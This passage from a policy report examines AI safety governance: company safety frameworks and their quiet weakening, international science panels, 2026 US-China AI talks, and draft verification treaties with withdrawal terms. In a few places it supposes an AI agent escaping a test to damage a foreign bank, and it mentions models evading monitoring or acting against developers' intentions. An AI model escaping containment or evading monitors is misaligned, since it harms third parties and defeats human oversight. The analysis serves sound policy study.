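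Companies may also fail to do what they committed to in their frameworks. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document on the model's capabilities and tests, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, omitted those thresholds.

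An earlier comparison covers the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent.

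These scores are not comparable with those for the Seoul frameworks, because Wang and colleagues gave full credit for any adequate public evidence. The scores may also be too low, since a company might protect its weights well but keep the details secret. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it can't show whether companies did less once the White House lost interest. But it does show that compliance was already patchy under the administration that had asked for the commitments.

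### Changes that companies did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and found that seven companies had revised theirs. Zhu identified 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions and coded each as unchanged, strengthened, weakened or removed. Of the changes traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, disclosed the important changes. Companies clearly announced about 36 per cent of them, mentioned another 34 per cent too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed or in which direction, and did not mention the remaining 30 per cent. They did not clearly announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Yet the Seoul commitments had required companies to explain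 such changes publicly.

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic has the most versions in the collection. Zhu checked about a third of the 710 entries and found few errors in whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. The judgments about announcements needed many more corrections, most of which made the companies look better. No second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the weakening is too common for a few coding errors to explain.

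Some weakening may also be reasonable. A company that learns a test doesn't work should drop it, and removing the promise to run that test would count against the company in Zhu's figures. But if the company doesn't mention the change, readers can't tell whether it was a correction or a retreat.

### Why companies kept publishing

After Paris, summit declarations no longer put pressure on companies to keep their Seoul promises. Even so, companies did not abandon their frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. But many of the promises in the frameworks became weaker.

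Law is probably part of the reason. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework and its updates to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, the new version with a justification. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

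Anthropic's behaviour shows the effect of the California law most clearly. In December 2025 the company published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the company's promise there to justify changes within thirty days follows the wording of the law almost exactly. By July 2026 the document was in its fourth version. Anthropic lists the changes between versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list.

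The laws can't fully explain the first wave of frameworks, which came out before California had passed its law and before the EU had finished its code. The Seoul deadline explains them better. Each company had publicly promised to publish by a set date, and anyone could see who had missed it. Some may also have hoped that publishing would persuade governments not to regulate them, or wanted to be ready if governments did.

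A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. "We may consider a pause" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". California requires a company to justify a weaker framework but doesn't stop it from adopting one. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use framework scores to judge a company's exposure to AI risks. This might encourage companies to promise more, but they didn't measure that effect.

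Competition also weakens the frameworks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. Several other companies also measure the risk of their models against what competitors have released. A company can defend this, because holding back may achieve little if a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But if every company follows this rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for all. The departure of one leading developer could then weaken several frameworks at once, as with the conditional cuts in Barrett's climate model.

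### How the shared scientific report is written

The governments at Bletchley also started the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular assessment of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the report's second edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then a combined draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organizations. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text, and they made no policy recommendations. A government can criticise a draft but can't block a sentence in it, so a powerful state has little to bargain over.

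For the first edition, 30 countries nominated experts to the panel, including the United States and China. The second edition lists 29, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final report. The report gives no reason. The decision fits the administration's record in Paris and in other international bodies, but any motive drawn from that record is an inference.

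Every other government on the first list, including China, stayed after the United States left. Many American experts also continued to contribute, as they did in climate science when their government left. Researchers from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers.

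The report is more vulnerable to a British withdrawal. Nine of the 14 people named in its secretariat work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. A new host would have to replace most of the secretariat.

Some scientific cooperation never depended on US government support. In May 2026 Singapore held a meeting on which problems AI safety researchers should work on first, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from the American one. Rival companies can agree on research questions fairly easily because this doesn't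 oblige any of them to delay a product.

### The vote at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created its own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss the panel's work. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating them without a vote, so the United States did not try to defeat it.

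In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's 40 experts, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role, but China and many American allies supported the appointments. Because no country has a veto in the General Assembly, the panel went ahead. The Assembly had already scheduled the first two meetings of the Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

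Within days of that vote, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which also calls for international cooperation on AI. The declaration created no body to examine AI on behalf of all governments, whereas the UN panel will keep producing assessments even if the United States objects to them. But the panel and Bengio's team, like the safety institutes, cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model.

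## The 2026 AI arrangements between the United States and China

Three months after voting against the UN's AI panel, the United States began discussing AI safety directly with China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Nearly all frontier AI comes from these two countries, so an agreement between them could in principle cover more of it than a large network without China. But neither government has agreed to let the other assess its models.

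### Beijing in May

Trump left Beijing without a signed AI agreement. According to briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026), he told reporters that the two sides had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", a loose term for safety limits. The Next Web called his remarks more a "procedural signal" than a policy announcement.

The two governments reported different results. China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* about a week later. American officials also seemed to disagree. Trump said that Nvidia's H200 chip had come up, while his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls. Both could be right if the leaders discussed sales of the chip but not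 the export rules, though outsiders cannot verify this.

### Washington in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. This was the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it their first AI dialogue, but officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

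Trump then played down expectations for the summit. On 24 September he wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late on 25 September the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day.

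The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

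### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is as close as the arrangements come to the work of the AI institutes. Sharing methods falls short of review, because each country would still test only its own models.

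Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI. He also said they had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC about a second agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in two ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no *major* military operation should start without human involvement.

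Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave an AI system to choose every target. Under the first, a person would have to take part in each choice, although that may not mean much, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would still count as "involved". More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

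### What both governments confirm

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official September wording from the White House and China's State Council. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of Shenzhen, and the American claims about it come from the interviews with Trump and Bessent.

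| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects" the term but wrote "AI" |
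| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Not in Xinhua's report on Shenzhen |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said the leaders agreed they were a good idea | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Human control | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |

Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so they presumably count the September talks as the first. The small difference over the date could matter, because an October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one.

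The White House announced that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing replied politely without adopting it. The disagreement is mostly about courtesy, but it shows how readily the White House can describe Chinese politeness as agreement, which is a reason for caution about Shenzhen.

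The claims about Shenzhen have much weaker support. Xi spoke of human control, but Xinhua presented this as something the two countries should do and did not mention weapons or armed forces. It quoted Trump only as wanting more cooperation on "super intelligence", which he listed with farm products and energy. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such accounts are short and selective, so an omission doesn't prove that Trump or Bessent was wrong. But China could later deny having promised anything about military AI without contradicting its own record of the meeting.

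### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's report on the summit nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

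The channel seems to have been further behind. The title of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) indicates that on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the channel, the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in his speech on 10 November, described the channel as something the two countries were still establishing. A week after the speech, public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments therefore seem to have agreed in September to have a channel and left its design for later.

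A warning system needs an agreed threshold and someone on duty in each country, and there is no public evidence of either. However, two months is a short time to set up such a system, and governments might reasonably keep some details secret.

### Rivalry in the same week

A few hours before he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States would oppose regulation of AI, but news agencies reported his words differently. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), based on reports from the White House press pool, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), a report for AP, says he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. Turkey's state news agency also reported the word "globalist".

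If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, and it is hard to see what "minimum guardrails" could add. If he said "globalist", as two of the three agencies reported, he was rejecting rules made by many countries together, which leaves room for a deal with Xi. The second version better fits the conduct of his administration, which opposed the UN panel but agreed to the dialogue with China. In the same speech, he described AI as almost completely good but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

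The United States was also trying to slow China's AI development. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, though Bessent reported few orders. Around the same time, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led effort to build secure supply chains for chips, minerals and computing among friendly countries. Joining Pax Silica doesn't open a country's models to review.

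Xi met Trump anyway, which suggests that both governments can keep their AI talks separate from their rivalry, at least for a few days. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military pledge, but in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and described an American lead as the best defence against them. If each side is trying to stay ahead or catch up, it has reason to guard even its testing methods, because a detailed test for a dangerous ability can reveal how advanced its own models are.

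### Whether two states are enough

The bilateral talks include China, which has never been part of the network of AI institutes. A rule that the United States and China both followed would cover almost every frontier developer, compared with very few if only other countries followed it. Two governments can also decide faster than the 87 countries that signed the New Delhi declaration, without weakening a text to satisfy the others.

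An incident channel could also prevent retaliation for an accident mistaken for an attack, which review would not. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese bank's computers. Investigators in Beijing trace the damage to American servers and may think it was deliberate. The US government gains by calling first, because an explanation is far more useful before any retaliation than after it. In such a case, that incentive makes the channel self-enforcing without inspections.

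If the agent copies the bank's files and nobody in China notices, Washington has good reason to keep quiet, because a call would reveal an embarrassing failure that Beijing might never have discovered. Each government would tend to use the channel for incidents the other was going to notice anyway, whereas reviews are most useful for finding problems that a government or company would rather hide.

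A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. Anyone can download China's strongest open-weight model, so a criminal in a third country could use it to cause a serious incident before Chinese officials knew. And a channel between two governments doesn't warn any others. If the escaped agent had also reached a British hospital, the British government would depend on the United States or China choosing to tell it.

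The published terms don't provide for review, regular data exchange or inspection. Neither government committed to submitting models for testing or sharing results. By contrast, the same US administration was pressing Beijing for reciprocal site visits on nuclear weapons. The military pledge would be especially hard to check, because satellite images of a drone can't show whether a person approved its target. Some proposed treaties would add verification, but neither leader has publicly committed to one.

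A hotline doesn't need inspectors, so it would be unfair to call the arrangements a failure for lacking them. Critics have a stronger case when they object to treating the hotline as a substitute for review. Even if it worked perfectly, each government would learn of some accidents after they had begun, and neither would learn before a release whether the other's new model could break into its power grid.

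The arrangements also depend heavily on two men. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Biden administration's experience shows what can happen when a leader leaves office. After the Geneva meeting, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, and by 2026 the two governments were setting up an AI dialogue as if for the first time. But the idea of human control returned under Trump, who agreed with Biden on very little, so the two countries' shared interest in it may outlast the meetings.

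The arrangement has only two parties, so it would end if either left, as inspections under New START did. Leaving would also be easier than under New START, because neither government has announced a treaty with a notice period. A government could just stop answering. The arrangement includes no safety review, so the loss would be a useful warning system.

Trump and Xi's next opportunity to add to these arrangements is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for a fourth time. They also have tariff cuts to complete and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and either could leave little time to discuss who should staff the AI channel.

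## Proposed treaties to verify limits on AI, and their exit clauses

Neither the United States nor China can check what the other tells it in their AI dialogue. Researchers have drafted treaties that would let them check, mostly by capping the computing power used to train a model and looking for anyone who exceeds the cap. Most of the checks need the consent of the state under inspection, so they would stop if it left. The proposals differ widely on what a state would have to do when it leaves. One would require four months' notice, while another would also require the state to give up its AI chips.

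### What inspectors would have to establish

Under an AI treaty, each state would declare its large data centers and what it had run on them, and the other side would try to verify that the declaration was true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides this task into four parts: confirming that the declared work took place as described, that the models follow the rules, that the known data centers did no other large job, and that there are no hidden data centers. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever part the inspectors were worst at. For example, it could build an undeclared data center underground, which even perfect sensors in every declared one would not detect.

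The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller jobs would intrude on ordinary businesses, and inspectors would struggle to tell small violations from measurement errors. A treaty could therefore limit the training of frontier models more easily than it could stop someone from using a model for a single cyberattack.

### Six layers of verification

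Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it observes | Host state's consent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data each chip processes | Needed | Some features exist, but are probably hackable |
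| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needed | Best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and similar signs of activity | Needed | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Needed for the best versions | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Needed | Could start soon |
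| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepts can find | Not needed | Already in use |

The chips could provide the most detailed information. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job, such as which code and data produced a certain model. But hardware security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high safety certification. Engineers often can't repair such flaws once a chip is made. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

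Separate devices avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing chips. A network tap copies a sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare that sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. Tapping all the traffic would require changes to proprietary hardware that manufacturers sometimes package with the chip.

Sensors are simpler but less precise. Suppose a data center's power use suggests that 100,000 chips were busy all month, but its declared jobs would have needed only 80,000. Inspectors would ask about the other 20,000 and rerun random parts of the declared jobs on their own chips to confirm that those jobs were real. But if the power estimate could be off by 10 percent, a state could still hide the work of 10,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale.

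The layers that depend on people need little new technology. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and the Gemini paper lists 1,254, and a violation involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. But a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and such a team could shrink as AI takes over more engineering work.

Inspectors would have to do all this without stealing the models. One solution is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and operate in a room the host controls. The host allows its models into the cluster but lets only a short answer out, such as "pass" or "fail". In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related method that relies on security features in the chips.

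Once its withdrawal took effect, a state could remove the taps and sensors and stop the interviews. Other governments would then have to rely on intelligence gathering and any employees willing to contact them. Satellites would help, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement because a state can build facilities underground or underwater. The network that monitors nuclear tests would lose much less if a state left.

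Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep running are a possible exception. If the other parties stopped renewing the licences, the departing state's chips would slow down or stop, at least until its engineers bypassed the licence check. Baker and colleagues warn that such a system could be used as a weapon, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### A ban led by the United States and China

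The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It proposes a halt that could last decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval. Anyone could own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring, because 16 chips running at full speed would take two years to reach the ban's limit. Larger groups of chips would have to be in monitored facilities.

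The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the draft's limit would produce a model as capable as one that today takes 243 times as much computation.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Verification would therefore rely heavily on the two countries' intelligence agencies, which are expected under the draft to check compliance independently.

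Part of the draft may already be out of date. It lets members keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By November 2026, a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). If running a model can advance AI research, inspectors must also find out what each model is working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder than detecting training, and perhaps impossible.

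### What a departing state would give up

Article XV of the draft lets a state leave with twelve months' notice, under the same kind of "extraordinary events" clause as earlier arms control treaties. During that year, the state must help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the council approves or permanently disable them.

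Under the Vienna Convention, a state's treaty duties normally end when its withdrawal takes effect. Scher and colleagues want the main restriction to still bind a state after it leaves. In their view, a state that withdraws gives up its right to AI infrastructure. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

If the state kept its chips and used them to pursue superintelligence, the others could take "protective actions" under Article XII. They would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centers. Members promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation or retaliate for it, but a state that had left, the most likely target, would no longer be bound by that promise.

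Scher and colleagues admit that it is difficult in practice to create barriers to leaving. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions rather than give up its weapons. They therefore list stronger options, which they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install "kill switches" in each other's data centers, new chips could require licences from several countries, or states could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

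Placing data centers abroad would avoid the need to bomb the owner's territory, but it requires a host that both powers trust and neither can intimidate. A small neutral country might hesitate to confiscate hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computers from the United States, and a large country would have its own reasons to want them. The owner would also lose access to the computers if a war cut its connection to the host.

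### Four months' notice

Finke worries instead that a country outside the treaty could overtake its members. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training, and an outsider then buys enough chips to match them and starts building a data center. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap when it finished. If the treaty required twelve months' notice, they would remain under the cap for another eight months while the outsider trained models.

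Four months is a fairly short notice period, since about 72 per cent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer. But it may become too long if companies learn to build faster.

The calculation changes when the departing state is already a leading AI power. Suppose the treaty lets countries run existing models, and country A has ten frontier data centers running them while country B has one. A gives notice of withdrawal. B does the same the next day and immediately starts building a second data center. Both want to train a new model that would take one data center 20 months.

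| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers when A gives notice | 10 | 1 |
| Data centers four months later | 10 | 2 |
| Time to train the new model | 2 months | 10 months |

B can double its capacity during the four-month notice period, but A can switch all ten data centers to training on its first day outside the treaty and still finish eight months before B. In practice, A would probably have used those four months to build as well.

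Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips. At half its theoretical speed, it would take about half an hour to perform the 10²⁴ calculations that Scher and colleagues would allow. Notice of withdrawal from a treaty would warn other governments that such computing could follow, but it would not remove the chips.

Article XV would work if the departing state obeyed it, but a state that leaves to build superintelligence has a strong reason not to. The twelve-month withdrawal period would still be useful, because monitors would remain in the state's data centers and could see early whether chips were being removed. Other governments would then have most of a year to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare to leave as well.

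The right notice period depends on whether members are in more danger from one another, which favors a long period, or from outsiders, which favors a short one. Finke would include no withdrawal clause at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is an awkward precedent because it allowed members to leave after about 14 years, as Japan did.

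Finke would also limit the agreement to five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government that was losing patience might wait for the end date instead of withdrawing early. But AI companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race.

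### A treaty that stops only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a set amount of computation only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and each developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

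The proposals reviewed would begin oversight at different thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models.

A conditional treaty restricts its members less than a ban, because most development would continue. A state would therefore have less to gain by leaving, at least until the network paused one of its companies. The network would then need strong evidence to justify the pause, and it might not have it. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. A government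 that wanted to protect its leading company could dispute almost any result.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. This would resolve unclear cases against the developer, but it would also stop more models and so give governments more reason to leave.

The existing network of AI institutes is far from able to fill this role, because it has no means of enforcement and no Chinese member. If the United States joined a conditional treaty and then left, the network would also lose its authority over the American companies that most needed oversight.

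### Limits agreed among companies

AI companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits for the industry (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

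Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

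Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its own figures first, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting computation. Perplexity reflects at least some improvements in efficiency, which a cap on computation misses.

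Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

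Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

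Even with better measures, a company could still leave. It would have no treaty to withdraw from or notice to give, and could train a larger model without publishing the figures. OpenAI's *our principles* anticipates periods when the company will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The document also says OpenAI expects to revise its positions, and promises to be open about when, how and why. Companies that made a similar promise in Seoul often did not keep it.

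Outsiders could check some of these limits with the methods that Baker and colleagues describe. A trusted cluster could measure a model's loss on text the company had never seen, but the company would still have to hand over its best model rather than a weaker one.

Competition is the greater danger, because a company that stops at a limit may lose customers to one that continues. Even open-weight models are close behind, so if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped and a third company did not, they could expect to lose their lead within months. Each would then have an excuse to resume.

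One advantage of a company agreement over a treaty is that it need not end when a government leaves. American developers could keep their limits after the United States withdrew, as long as the US government allowed it.

### Whether a great power would sign

The main objection to Article XV is that a penalty strong enough to hold a great power in the treaty will also keep it from joining. Governments value an exit because they can't be sure what they will want in ten years. Finke adds that a state that feels trapped becomes more likely to cheat.

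Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency, and adding the harsher terms as political support grows. They expect leaders to become worried enough once they understand the risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should motivate them. But a government that worried would not want to leave anyway, so the penalty matters most if a government signs and later stops being afraid, perhaps after an election. Today's leaders may not want to bind a successor who disagrees with them.

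Finke's reply relies on the nuclear precedent. States that feared nuclear war accepted inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too expensive or intrusive. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections in return for nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to inspect each other under the 1991 START treaty, but either could leave with six months' notice. The precedent therefore supports intrusive inspections between great powers, but not penalties for leaving.

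A penalty for leaving is easier to accept when it applies to both sides, because each government also gains if the other cannot leave. At present the exchange would suit China better, because it would give up fewer chips than the United States and gain protection from an American race for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would surrender its lead. To agree, Washington would need to fear the technology more than it valued that lead.

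Smaller states have stronger reasons to join and stay. Under the draft, only members could own large numbers of AI chips, and non-members would face export controls. If the United States and China enforced these rules together, few other countries could build frontier AI alone. If one of them left, the other would have to enforce the rules against a country that designs or makes its own chips.

Great powers may also have less to fear from the military threat than it seems. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents for sabotage and air strikes, but neither country had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested one, the Security Council responded with sanctions. China is unlikely to bomb a data center in Tennessee, and American leaders know it. Article XII might therefore do little to discourage the United States from joining the treaty or from leaving it.

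Kill switches and licensed chips would be more credible because using them wouldn't require starting a war. That also makes them harder to accept, since a rival could shut down a country's AI in a crisis unrelated to the treaty. The technology isn't ready either. Governments could begin by requiring licences only for new chips. Leaving the treaty would then do a country little harm at first, but more each year as its old chips wore out. A government that expected to want to leave eventually would therefore have good reason to do so early.

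## What the record of withdrawals since 1914 shows

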